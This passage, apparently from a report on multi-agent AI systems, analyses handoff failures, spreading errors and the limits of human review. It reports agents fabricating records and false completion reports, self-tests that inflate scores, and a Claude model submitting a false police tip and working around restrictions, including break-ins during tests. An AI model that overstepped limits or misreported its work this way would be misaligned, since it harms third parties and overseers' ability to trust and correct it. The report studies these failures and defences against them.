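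This makes e hard to measure. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) looked for a loss rate per handoff in 1,642 traces, the logs of individual runs, from seven multi-agent systems. Misalignment between agents showed up in 53.3 per cent of the traces. The labels apply to whole runs, so the estimated rate depends on how many handoffs each run contained. If every run had ten handoffs, the formula would put e at 7.3 per cent, and with fifty it would be 1.5 per cent. The handoffs were hard to count because the systems kept their logs in different formats and two of the first counting methods were badly wrong. Treating every misdirected sub-agent as a total loss also exaggerates the loss, since such a sub-agent usually returns something usable. The 3 per cent is best treated as an illustration.

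### Repairing the handoff

The most direct remedy is a handoff with required fields. Sun and colleagues took 64 handoffs, most of which no longer made clear that the restriction was binding, and added four statements to each: that the action was blocked, what had to happen first, who could approve it, and what to do in the meantime. The share of runs in which the last agent recognised the restriction rose from 6.2 to 99.2 per cent, and forbidden actions fell from 85.2 per cent to zero. In a related test, stating plainly that the action was blocked was enough to eliminate forbidden actions. Adding only the missing requirement hardly helped, as 73.4 per cent of runs still ended in a forbidden action.

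Agent B could fill in a similar form for each task, with the ticket numbers, what the customers wanted, any limits such as "only on the old version", and the person to ask. Ordinary software can then reject a task with an empty field, but it can't tell whether the contents are true. If B wrongly writes "none" under limits, the form will still pass. The researchers inserted statements they knew to be correct, so their result shows how much good fields help but not how reliably a model fills them in. A form also can't supply what the writer never noticed. When Liu asked for a ledger of what the agent had confirmed, ruled out and left open, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.57 out of five, compared with 1.65 for an ordinary note.

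Another option is to leave the handoff unchanged and instruct the last agent to check for authorisation. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, this cut forbidden actions from 85.2 to 1.6 per cent, but 95.3 per cent of the handoffs remained defective. Any other agent that reads the same handoff without that instruction still has the original problem. Some limits can instead become permissions. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, several early proposals would narrow an agent's authority at each handoff, so that a sub-agent whose job is to summarise can't write to anything. That would work for a rule such as "don't touch the billing code", but "fix this only for customers on the old version" is difficult to express as a permission.

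Giving agents access to the original record deals with omissions that no form anticipates. Liu recommends storing the raw record outside the agents' working context and giving it to whoever writes the next summary. In the experiments, a 300-character note by a writer who could read the record was about as useful as an ordinary 1,500-character note. Srivastava and colleagues plan a simpler version for their own system, in which the sub-agent receives the interface specification as a file instead of the orchestrator's paraphrase.

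At the firm, each of B's tasks could link to its 15 tickets, and C could read them before changing any code. Over 40 tasks, C would reread all 600 tickets, which is probably manageable. In longer chains the rereading grows, and so does the amount of text in front of each agent, which orchestrators try to limit by delegating. More text may also weaken the rules, since failures in Gamage's trials rose with the number of tokens in the conversation. Gamage suggests restating the prohibitions at least every seven turns for Qwen 3.5 and every ten for Mistral Large 3.

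If a required field is empty, the agent should stop and ask. Models don't ask enough on their own. The best model tested by Srivastava and colleagues got 65 per cent of the relevant requirements from the simulated customer, while human participants got 83 per cent. A software rule that stops the work when a field is empty is therefore safer than relying on the model to notice. But Agent B has only the summaries, so C's question has to go to the customer or one of the two engineers. At five minutes each, a question about every task would take more than three hours a day. An agent can also get round the rule by filling the field with a guess. *Lost in Delegation* notes that models add unsupported information to the requests they delegate, although they do the same when working alone.

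The last safeguard is to check the final result against the first request. At the firm, D would have to compare C's change with the customers' tickets. If D compares it with B's task instead, D can confirm only that C did what B asked, and B may have misunderstood the customers.

An agent's report that it has finished a task is not enough to show that it has. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) tested agents when the software between the model and the computer could garble commands. The agents reported 665 of 949 failed runs as completed. The tests agents write for their own work are also too generous. In the experiments by Srivastava and colleagues, 86 of 132 builds scored near-perfectly on the agents' own tests. When Claude Opus 4.8 went on improving its builds, its own scores rose by 16.9 points on average, while the independent scores rose by only 3.2.

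Sometimes the first request is the wrong thing to check against, because the customer has changed their mind. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, tested eight models in conversations where the user added, replaced and withdrew requirements. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 59 per cent of tasks completely when it got the final request in one message, but only 18 per cent when it had to work out the same request from the most changeable conversations. Length explained little of the drop, since equally long conversations without changes scored almost as well as a single message. Two systems that summarised the history averaged 0.354 and 0.392, about the same as the 0.367 without a summary, probably because a summary can keep both an old requirement and its replacement. Keeping an explicit list of current requirements raised the score to 0.467, and supplying the correct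 list raised it to 0.549, still well short of the 0.778 for a single message.

Suppose a customer of the firm asks for an export button on Monday, then writes on Tuesday that they have found the existing one. If agent D checks the new button against Monday's ticket, it will approve a feature the customer no longer wants.

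## How do errors and pointless loops spread when no one is checking?

Handoffs can also add things that nobody asked for. One agent makes up a detail and others build on it, two agents keep replying to each other long after the exchange is useful, or an agent does something on a stranger's website and its owner finds out weeks later. Each of these has a documented case, and no single remedy will work for all three.

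### A contact list that never existed

AI Village is a public experiment in which several agents, each with a computer and internet access, share a group chat and pursue long-term goals with little supervision. In May 2025 the goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event* describes how one of the four agents, OpenAI's o3, invented a mailing list of 93 people and told another agent, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to look it up. Sonnet treated this as an instruction to create a file, and made an empty one with "Mailing-List-Export-93" in its name.

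All four agents spent four days trying to recover a list that had never existed, even though several people repeatedly told them so. An empty file with the right name looks just like one that has lost its contents. Claude Opus 4 eventually tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and produced a list of the agents themselves and the project's helpdesk.

The search took little time, at most 32 agent-hours, because the agents ran for about two hours a day. It matters more that all four agents came to rely on something one of them had invented. AI Village thinks that o3 made things up more often than the others, and that the others tended to take its claims at face value and save them to memory. A staff member told the agents the same thing on day 73 of the project, in a message that appears in AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*. According to the summary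 on that page, which Claude wrote and which may contain mistakes, o3 even reported SHA-256 hashes for files that didn't exist. A hash is a fingerprint computed from a file's contents, so quoting one normally suggests that somebody has the file.

Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* explains how summaries help a made-up claim survive. Within one session, an agent can check its log to see what it actually did. After several rounds of summarising, only the conclusion is left, and the next agent starts from there.

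Separate memories may also explain why the corrections failed. Suppose, for illustration, that each agent independently has a 70 per cent chance of remembering a correction. All four then drop the list only 24 per cent of the time (0.7⁴), and any agent that still has it can pass it back to the others in the chat. This makes a group harder to correct than one agent. Searching didn't help either, because failing to find a lost file looks the same as failing to find an imaginary one.

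Agents built on similar models may make the same mistakes, but these four shared this one despite coming from three companies. They were also 2025 models, and current ones are much better, but the problem hasn't disappeared. In March 2026, AI Digest recorded agents in the same experiment repeatedly reporting that they had created GitHub issues that didn't exist. The agents then had to work out which of their 30 or more attempts to contact outsiders were real.

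Similarly, agent B at the five-agent firm might write in a task that customers are losing data, though none of the 15 tickets mentions it. Agent C then adds a safeguard against data loss, and agent E tells the 15 customers that the firm has fixed a data-loss bug. Some of them write back in alarm to ask what they have lost. Agent A summarises these replies as tickets about data loss, and the next evening B has real tickets that support the claim it made up.

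### Two agents that kept each other busy

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of agents that had email accounts, a chat server, lasting memory and control of their own virtual machines. As part of this, they tested whether someone other than the owner could trap the agents in a loop. One researcher deliberately caused a loop by telling two agents, Ash and Flux, that whenever one of them posted a message, the other should reply with its thoughts and a follow-up question.

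The exchange went on for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. The agents designed a coordination protocol that the researcher hadn't requested, and Flux scheduled a background job to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely. But the agents were following the researcher's instruction, which had no stopping condition.

The other attempts suggest that the missing end condition mattered a good deal. When a researcher asked Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed, it waited about three minutes and stopped. When the researcher then asked it to monitor a file that its own checks would modify, Ash started two background scripts that would run forever and reported that the setup was complete. The researcher asked what would happen with ten such files. Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and processes that would be hard to stop later, but it left the two scripts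 running and offered to build a larger version.

A false alarm inspired the tests. Two agents seemed to be stuck in an endless exchange, and their owner panicked and took Flux down, then learned that a person had been prompting them every few messages. The owner couldn't tell from the messages whether anyone wanted the conversation.

This evidence doesn't show how often loops start by themselves. Agents in the study rarely used their scheduling tools to act on their own and usually asked their owners for detailed instructions, and many scheduled jobs failed to run because of software bugs. But Shapira and colleagues cite evidence of loops elsewhere. Cemri and colleagues (2025) found circular exchanges and spirals of token use across seven frameworks for building multi-agent systems, and in a 2025 experiment, malicious text planted in an agent's input set off endless loops more than 80 per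 cent of the time.

The nine-day loop between Ash and Flux cost surprisingly little. It used not much more than the 47,210 tokens in Monperrus's example of a single fix. At $4 per million tokens, Mboizi's figure for new input to GPT-5.6 Sol, the whole exchange would cost about 24 cents. The background scripts could cost even less, since an ordinary script runs on the owner's server without calling a model.

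Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, argues that runaway resource use is a structural problem, not just a result of careless engineering. An operating system can limit how much memory or time a program takes, but it has no information about the program's purpose, so it can't weigh the value of letting it continue against the resources it would use. Foster therefore thinks an agent, which chooses its actions as it goes, needs a budget tied to its goal.

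The five-agent firm could get into a loop even if nobody attacked it. Suppose 20 customers a day start a ten-day holiday and set an out-of-office message that answers every email. Agent E writes to them, their automatic replies arrive as new tickets, and E answers those the next day. Before long, about 200 of the 600 daily tickets would be out-of-office messages. Each reply would be polite and correct, and agent A could easily summarise them.

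### A false tip to the police

The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that late in the evening of 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a website where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved murders. The model claimed to have seen someone who matched the description near a street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch. Anthropic had been running an automated test in which the model made up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and then carried them out.

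Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the instructions did not rule out submitting forms. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the page had no description of a suspect that anyone could match, and the model left the tip's contact fields blank. Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that Claude was producing example content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone. That seems plausible, but the model's intent would have made no difference to a detective who followed up the tip.

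The tip never reached investigators because it ended up in the website's spam. Police officials didn't explain why it went there, so this may have been luck. They said a person vets every tip before anyone acts on it, which is a better safeguard than the spam filter because it doesn't depend on recognising an AI.

Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and nine days later notified the police, who had not known about it. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident unacceptable, objected that an AI had passed off an invented story as a human witness's account, and asked Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards. The tip did almost no practical harm, but for just over ten weeks nobody at either organisation knew there was anything to correct.

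Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the false tip alongside other cases, including some on US government websites. The company judges that they all had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than earlier incidents in which Claude gained access to other organisations' systems. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that most of them were forms of "persistence", in which Claude can't finish a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case, an unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. In another, Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission, but submitted several times because it expected one more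 confirmation page.

Owners find out so late partly because there are so many records to search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the search for the more serious cases, in which Claude broke into real systems during security tests. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access, which staff found in August while collecting records for METR. These contained a fourth incident, from January.

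Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. This found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Anthropic published the result on 9 September, and the false police tip came to light 19 days later. The search was thorough, but it depended on someone first deciding what to look for, and a search for break-ins wouldn't necessarily find a politely worded false tip submitted through a form.

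Sometimes one error keeps another from spreading. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes how Claude agents in AI Village tried to send about 300 emails to charities and game journalists in two weeks. Most of the emails contained factual errors or inventions, but only a few dozen reached anybody because the agents had also made up most of the addresses. Better agents would presumably use correct addresses, so more of the errors would reach people if the text didn't improve as quickly.

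### Where failures begin and why later agents seldom repair them

All of these failures began early. The list began with something one agent made up, the relay with an instruction that had no stopping point, and the police tip with a set of prohibitions that didn't cover forms. Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic similarly found that many of its cases began with unclear or impossible tasks. The wider evidence is less clear, because labels on whole runs, like those in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, don't show at which handoff the trouble started.

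Later agents had chances to repair the damage but mostly didn't. In one test by Shapira and colleagues, Flux mistook its own chat messages for a second copy's and began posting its source code publicly to compare. Ash, watching the exchange, described the mistake exactly but didn't intervene. Flux sorted out the confusion after about six minutes. Ash could also list the dangers of the background scripts when asked, but did nothing about them. An agent that can identify a problem evidently won't always act on it, particularly if its instructions give it no reason to.

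Agents also need evidence to repair errors. Liu's agents could recover lost facts because each of them played the game for itself, but agents that only read one another's notes lack that advantage. Suppose that agent B at the firm makes a false claim, and that C, D and E would each independently catch it with probability 0.2 if they could compare it with the tickets. All three would miss it with probability 0.8³, or 51 per cent. If only C can see the tickets, and D and E see only C's conclusion, the claim goes uncaught 80 per cent of the time. Adding more agents that see only C's conclusion wouldn't lower that figure.

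### Ways to slow the spread

Several safeguards act on the spread itself, and how much they help varies widely between cases. The judgements in this table are estimates, since nobody has rerun the cases with the safeguards in place.

| Safeguard | Invented contact list | Nine-day relay | False police tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking unverified material | Large help, if every agent's memory kept the mark | None | None, unless the police could see the mark |
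| Checking against outside sources | Large help, if agents had to accept the result | None, as the problem wasn't a false claim | Little, as the task was to make up examples |
| Checkpoints that software enforces | Some help | Would have caught the scheduled job but not the conversation | Would have prevented it |
| Time limits | Would have shortened the search | Would have ended it | None |
| Spending limits | Little | Almost none | None |

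Marking means storing each claim with its source and a note of whether anything outside the model supports it. The entry for the contact list might have been "reported by o3, nobody has opened the file". Ordinary software should set the mark, because a model that invents a list can also invent a confirmation, as o3 did with its hashes. But a check that only looked for a file of that name would have passed once Sonnet had created the empty one. A useful mark would also have recorded that Sonnet made the file after o3's request and that it contained no contacts.

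The "unverified" mark also has to survive the next summary. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, repeated summarising weakened nearly every restriction, and there is little reason to expect the mark to do better in free text. A separate field that the summarising model can't edit would be safer. At the firm, B's claim about data loss could carry the field "supported by 0 of 15 tickets", as long as something other than B counted them.

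The agents eventually got a real guest list for the story event by checking an outside source. Two days before the event, Opus opened the sign-up form and found eight registrations, while the agents had been assuming there were none. But a check can go wrong if the agent consults the wrong source. *The Best Lack All Conviction* recounts an exchange in AI Village in which Claude Opus 4.5 reported answering a reader's comment on a blog. A Claude Sonnet agent searched its own blog, found no such comment and announced that it had discovered another false report of completed work. The comment was on Opus's blog. A careless check can therefore add a new error to the shared record and make it look verified.

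A correct check also has to change what the agents do. The agents kept searching for the contact list even after people told them it didn't exist, and they could hardly have had a better source. Staff could have ended the search if the system had let them delete the claim from all four memories, or restore the memories from a copy saved before o3 invented the list. But restoring a copy also discards the legitimate work done since, so it is reasonable after a day but wasteful after a month.

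A checkpoint stops the work until a person or a fixed rule lets it continue. It is the obvious safeguard for anything that leaves the organisation, such as the police form, but it needs to be part of the software. Haiku 4.5 had been instructed to stop before the final submission, and it misjudged which page was the last. If the browser had blocked form submissions, that mistake wouldn't have mattered.

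Anthropic has since cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) reports that, according to the police, the company also ended the test that produced the tip and added a validation step for future ones. Anthropic says its new blocking measures stopped all the reported cases when it tried them. That is encouraging, but the company already knew about those cases, so the result is weaker evidence that the measures would stop a new one.

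Firms remove checkpoints because checking takes up people's time. At half a minute each, checking 600 customer replies a day would take one of the firm's engineers five hours. The firm could instead hold for review only the replies that mention lost data, money or security, and send the rest after an hour's delay so that there is time to stop a bad batch.

Time limits would have been the most effective control on the relay between Ash and Flux. If every job expired after a day unless its owner renewed it, the exchange, the scheduled job and the two scripts would all have ended on the second day. The same rule would stop sub-agents that keep running after the agent that started them has finished. A spending limit would have missed all of these, because any cap high enough for one bug fix would have covered most of the nine days. Spending limits are useful against fast loops that use up a month's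 budget overnight.

Expiry dates sometimes end work that somebody still wants, and an owner who gets too many renewal requests will start to approve them without looking. It is better to limit the repeated action itself. At the firm, if agent E could answer the same customer only twice before an engineer looked, each out-of-office loop would end after two replies. This limit would also delay customers with long, complicated problems, but an engineer should probably read those anyway.

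## Can people still understand and supervise the work?

Nearly every safeguard against a spreading error eventually needs a person to check something. At the five-agent firm, that person is one of two engineers. If each can spend three hours a day on review, and a careful review of one code change takes 30 minutes, together they can review 12 of the day's 40 changes, or 30 per cent. The other 28 go out with only agent D's check.

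If the chain doubles its output to 80 changes a day, the same six hours cover 15 per cent of them. The firm can double the output by paying for more tokens, but carefully reading even 40 changes would take 20 hours a day, or seven engineers at three hours each. The six hours are also needed for other work. Checking every customer reply would take five hours, and answering one question about each task would take more than three.

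The engineers could instead read faster, spending nine minutes on each change, and get through all 40. The firm's records would then show that a person had approved everything it released, but the value of that approval would depend on what people notice in nine minutes.

### What reviewers miss

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people who knew some Python a coding agent and six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't catch. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functionality, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 of these defects (39 per cent). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five.

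In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant went beyond running the supplied tests, but the extra checks often couldn't have exposed the defect. Some participants reran the given example, for instance, or asked the agent to check its own work. In one task, code meant to total a member's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with one charge and an equal refund would have revealed this, because the balance should be zero. In five cases, participants produced output that exposed the defect but didn't recognise it.

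Every change that reaches the firm's engineers has already passed its tests, so any remaining defect is silent. If they read 12 changes picked at random, 30 per cent of the day's total, and catch 39 per cent of the silent defects in them, they catch about 12 per cent of all the day's silent defects (0.30 × 0.39). This is only a rough guide. The share of defects that participants fixed ranged from 8 to 75 per cent depending on the task. Participants who rated themselves advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent, and those who rated themselves beginners fixed 17 per cent. The firm's engineers know their own product and have more at stake, but reading changes to a large codebase is harder than reading a single function.

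Participants' vigilance seemed to wear off quickly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects right after a task in which the tests had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when they had seen one correct piece of work in between. The second group had only six people, so the evidence is weak, but at a firm where most changes are fine, engineers will nearly always have just seen a correct one.

A clearer display of what the agent did may not help much. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed an interface that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 participants found errors faster with it than with the standard list of steps, but their final accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. In an earlier round of the research, people who accepted a wrong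 answer often said the agent had followed a reasonable process. An engineer at the firm who reads a tidy trace of agent C's work could easily make the same mistake.

### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve many actions stop paying attention to what they approve. This is known as approval fatigue, and it may be why users of Claude Code approved more than nine in ten of its permission prompts. Attackers could exploit this habit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) refers to work at Google DeepMind on anticipated attacks that would wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.

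The approval rate for requests that people ought to refuse is better evidence of carelessness than the overall approval rate, since most requests may deserve approval. In the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), some of the agent's actions went further than they should have. Participants in the group with ordinary human approval saw 238 of these actions in prompts and allowed 96 of them, or 40 per cent.

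Asking people to review more can make a system less safe if their attention runs out. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion with a model in which the reviewer tires as requests accumulate, and safety first rises with the number of requests and then falls. In a simple version for the firm, we assume that the engineers catch 90 per cent of flawed changes when fresh, and that this rate drops by two percentage points for every change on the day's list. When they review 12 changes, they catch 66 per cent of the flawed ones, and when they review 40, they catch 10 per cent. If one change in ten is flawed, they find about 0.8 flawed changes a day by reviewing 12 and 0.4 by reviewing all 40.

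The best number in this example is 22 or 23, but that depends entirely on the assumed rate of tiring, which nobody has measured for this kind of work. The model's curve is presented as a reason to run a study with people. Whatever the exact number, a firm that requires approval for everything may get less supervision than one that requires it for half.

### How supervising wears down the supervisor

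In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation." The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared for the rare cases when they have to step in. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* applies this idea to AI agents. An engineer who no longer writes code gradually loses the skill needed to judge it, and may start to rely on shortcuts. Experienced developers, for example, sometimes treat an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do, or assume code is correct because it passes its tests.

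The same paper describes how this problem could reinforce itself. Companies often train models on what users approve of. If a tired reviewer approves a confident summary without reading the work behind it, training can count the approval as a success and make the model more likely to write similar summaries. The paper presents this as a risk and doesn't show that it has happened.

Some experimental evidence suggests that using AI gets in the way of learning. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average weren't significantly faster. These results matter most for new engineers, who might never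 learn the skills needed to review agent C's work. The experiments don't show that experienced engineers lose skills they already have.

People who work this way disagree about how much it matters if their coding skills erode. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Some worried that using Claude well requires supervising it, which takes the coding skills that heavy use may erode. The company calls this the paradox of supervision. One was more worried about being unable to supervise Claude safely than about losing the skills. Others were unconcerned because they expected their skills to come back if needed, or thought programming was moving to a higher level, as it did when programmers stopped managing memory by hand.

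The comparison with earlier programming tools holds up to a point. Few programmers can read the machine code their tools produce, and they manage well. But they can trust those tools to translate the same instruction the same way every time, which an agent doesn't do. When surveyed, more than half of respondents said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work, so most were still getting regular practice. Claude now writes most of the company's code, and an engineer's confidence from 2025 is weak evidence about what happens after years of mostly reading code.

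*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also answers the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent acts and asks the person to authorise it, often several steps into a plan. This difference supports the claim that supervision is harder, but it is weaker evidence that people can't learn to do it. Participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed 28 per cent of the silent defects in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after seeing how their earlier code had performed. They checked about as often as before, but their checks were better targeted. Practice may explain part of the gain, but reviewers probably improve when they find out what they missed. The firm could arrange this by sending each customer complaint to whoever approved the change.

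Other remedies are organisational. Reviewers can take breaks, rotate between tasks, or regularly do some of the work without AI, which a few of Anthropic's engineers already do on purpose. A firm can also watch for signs that review has become a formality, such as review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. All of this takes time, and the two engineers at the firm have only six hours.

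### Reviews in open-source AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of strained attention in public software projects run by AI developers. Using data on 2,135 code repositories from 224 organisations on GitHub, they compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with the nine months to June 2026. For each proposed change that went into the code within eight weeks, they recorded whether a person other than its author had reviewed it and how many comments people had left on specific lines, excluding reviews by bots.

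The amount of code grew much faster than the attention it got. A typical regular contributor submitted 6,260 lines in the first quarter of 2024 and 17,720 in the second quarter of 2026. By then about 17 per cent of proposed changes showed traces of AI use, such as a signature left by a coding tool. The real share must be higher, because many tools leave no trace. The researchers separated out 42 high-volume accounts, each with at least 300 changes accepted in a single quarter.

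| Kind of change | Reviewed by a person, early 2024 | Reviewed by a person, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI detected | 77% | 79% | 3.96 | 1.82 |
| AI detected | none found | 71% | none found | 1.44 |
| High-volume accounts | 49% | 20% | 1.83 | 0.80 |

People still reviewed most changes, but they wrote less than half as many comments per line. This is consistent with the firm's choice between reading a few changes carefully and approving all of them quickly.

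The fall in review comments is smaller per change than per line. In early 2024, reviewed changes without detected AI averaged about 370 lines and 1.45 comments. By June 2026, they averaged about 600 lines and 1.10 comments. Comments per change therefore fell by about a quarter, and the rest of the drop in comments per line came from changes getting longer. The trend is still worrying, because someone who reads 600 lines as carefully as 370 should normally find more to say. But some of the extra lines may need little comment, since the count includes automatically generated files.

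Comments are also a poor measure of understanding, because a reviewer who reads everything and finds nothing wrong leaves none, and one who lets an AI reviewer go first may have little to add. The figures for high-volume accounts depend heavily on which projects are in the sample. In the 332 repositories that were active throughout, people reviewed about 44 per cent of these accounts' changes in June 2026, against 20 per cent in the full sample. The gap in review rates between changes with and without detected AI also disappears when projects are weighted by their number of contributors.

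Bodkin and colleagues also quote laboratory staff who describe the same thing in their own work. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote that human researchers are losing the ability and the will to take ownership of work that models drive, and that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, said that staff have no real choice but to have one copy of the company's Astra model read what another has written, and that people were still reading the code a generation or so of models earlier. Three remarks don't show how common the experience is, but they come from people who know the tools well and have no obvious reason to play down their own competence.

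### Supervising without reading everything

People can supervise work without approving each part of it, by setting limits in advance, agreeing on a plan, stepping in when something looks wrong, or checking samples afterwards. The 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) did much of their supervising before the agent started, by restricting what it could do and drafting plans with it. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) studied a computational biology laboratory. According to the Social Science Research Council's summary of its findings, a supervisor needs to know what the system can and can't do, see enough of what it does, have real control over it, and be able to step in before a small divergence becomes a serious failure.

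*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising agents that operate a web browser, with 48 participants on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions when people supervised them through a plan, but plan-based supervision helped people less in correcting a problematic action already under way. Whether people stepped in depended partly on whether the risky moment seemed to call for judgement. The researchers conclude that involving people as much as possible doesn't make supervision effective, and that showing them the decisive moments in time to act helps more.

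This suggests that the firm's engineers should spend some of their six hours reading agent B's task list before agent C writes any code. Reading 40 short tasks at two minutes each takes 80 minutes. That could stop a pointless or misconceived change before any work goes into coding it, though the engineers would still be relying on B's account of the tickets, which may be wrong.

Supervisors can choose which finished changes to read based on how much harm a mistake could do. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends setting the level of review in advance for each kind of action. Low-risk browsing may need only a log and a check afterwards, while high-impact actions need a preview or explicit approval. OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, used similar tiers. It asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch it on sensitive sites such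 as email, and refused some high-risk tasks.

Suppose that 8 of the firm's 40 daily changes touch billing, customer data or access rights. If the engineers pick 12 changes at random, they will read on average 2.4 of those eight. If they take the risky ones first, they will read all eight in four hours and have two hours left for four others. This is a much better use of the time, and it is the strongest reason to think that reading 30 per cent could be enough. (It leaves no time for the task list, so in practice the engineers would have to drop two or three of the four extra changes.)

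The advantage lasts only while someone can read all the risky changes in a day. If output doubles, there will be 16, which would take eight hours to read. Low-risk changes can also do harm together, as when 30 small edits leave a program that nobody understands anymore.

The plan also depends on sorting the changes correctly by risk. When reviewers labelled 125 difficult agent actions for *Oversight Has a Capacity*, they agreed only moderately on which ones were risky. If agent B or C does the sorting, the same misunderstanding that spoils a change can also lead the agent to label it safe. The engineers should therefore pick the four extra changes at random from the 32 that look harmless, so that they can find mistakes in the sorting.

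Rules that people write in advance can also allow too much. In the experiment on permission policies, one group wrote its own rules for what the agent could do without asking. Among the first 94 participants analysed, these rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than ordinary approval did. People in that group also approved 67 per cent of the overreaching actions that still reached them, compared with 40 per cent under ordinary approval. The two groups reviewed different mixes of actions, so the difference in approval rates doesn't prove that writing rules made people careless.

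People already vary how closely they check the work. About 31 per cent of the software practitioners surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) review changes step by step, and the interviews suggest that scrutiny depends on the risk, the complexity of the task, time pressure and trust in the agent. Risk is a sensible guide, but trust is less reliable because it grows with every success. The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues suggests that one success may be enough to make someone less vigilant.

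Choosing what to read can also make the job more bearable. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) studied tutors who reviewed large numbers of AI conversations with students. A filter that let them choose which conversations to focus on made the work more stimulating, but they remained unsure whether their interventions made any difference.

### Comprehension audits

These methods all examine the agents' work, but Bodkin and colleagues propose a comprehension audit that examines the people responsible for it. Independent auditors choose a piece of work and ask those people to explain it, as in a thesis defense. Bodkin and colleagues designed the audit for laboratories that use AI to do AI research, where an error that gets into a trained model can be hard to fix.

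An audit covers a "contribution", a unit of work that changes the organisation's products or beliefs. It might be a new training method, or an experiment and its conclusions, and it might contain hundreds of separate code changes. The person or team that directed the work and accepted the result is responsible for all of it, however much of it AI did. The organisation proposes who will attend the audit, and the auditors check the names against the history of the work and can require others to attend.

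The auditors first study the work without telling the team. They then call a meeting of up to about 90 minutes at short notice, so that nobody has time to learn the material. The participants may use software to find and display things but not to compose answers. Different people can answer different questions, as long as someone can deal with each important part. The auditors want to know what the team understood when it approved the work, so anyone who learned something later has to say so.

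The proposal asks for three depths of understanding:

- **Deep understanding** of the design, of how the software behaves, and of the process, including why the team made its main choices.
- **Familiarity** with the key findings and with how the team analysed the results.
- **Limited understanding** of the inside of the AI model and the root causes of its behaviour, since nobody in the industry can fully explain these.

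The auditors then give one of three grades. A pass means the team could answer adequately on every part the auditors examined. A conditional pass means the team's understanding had a gap in something less critical, or one left by a colleague who has moved on, and the team must close it by a deadline. A failure means the team didn't understand something important.

After a failure, the organisation must pause the release of every system that depends on the work, including internal releases, until the team has fixed the problems and the auditors have confirmed it. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its permission to release anything and must withdraw the affected releases. If the meeting doesn't take place in time, the work goes on hold as though it had failed. Teams can appeal, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. Individuals face no disciplinary action, partly so that they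 have no reason to hide what they don't know.

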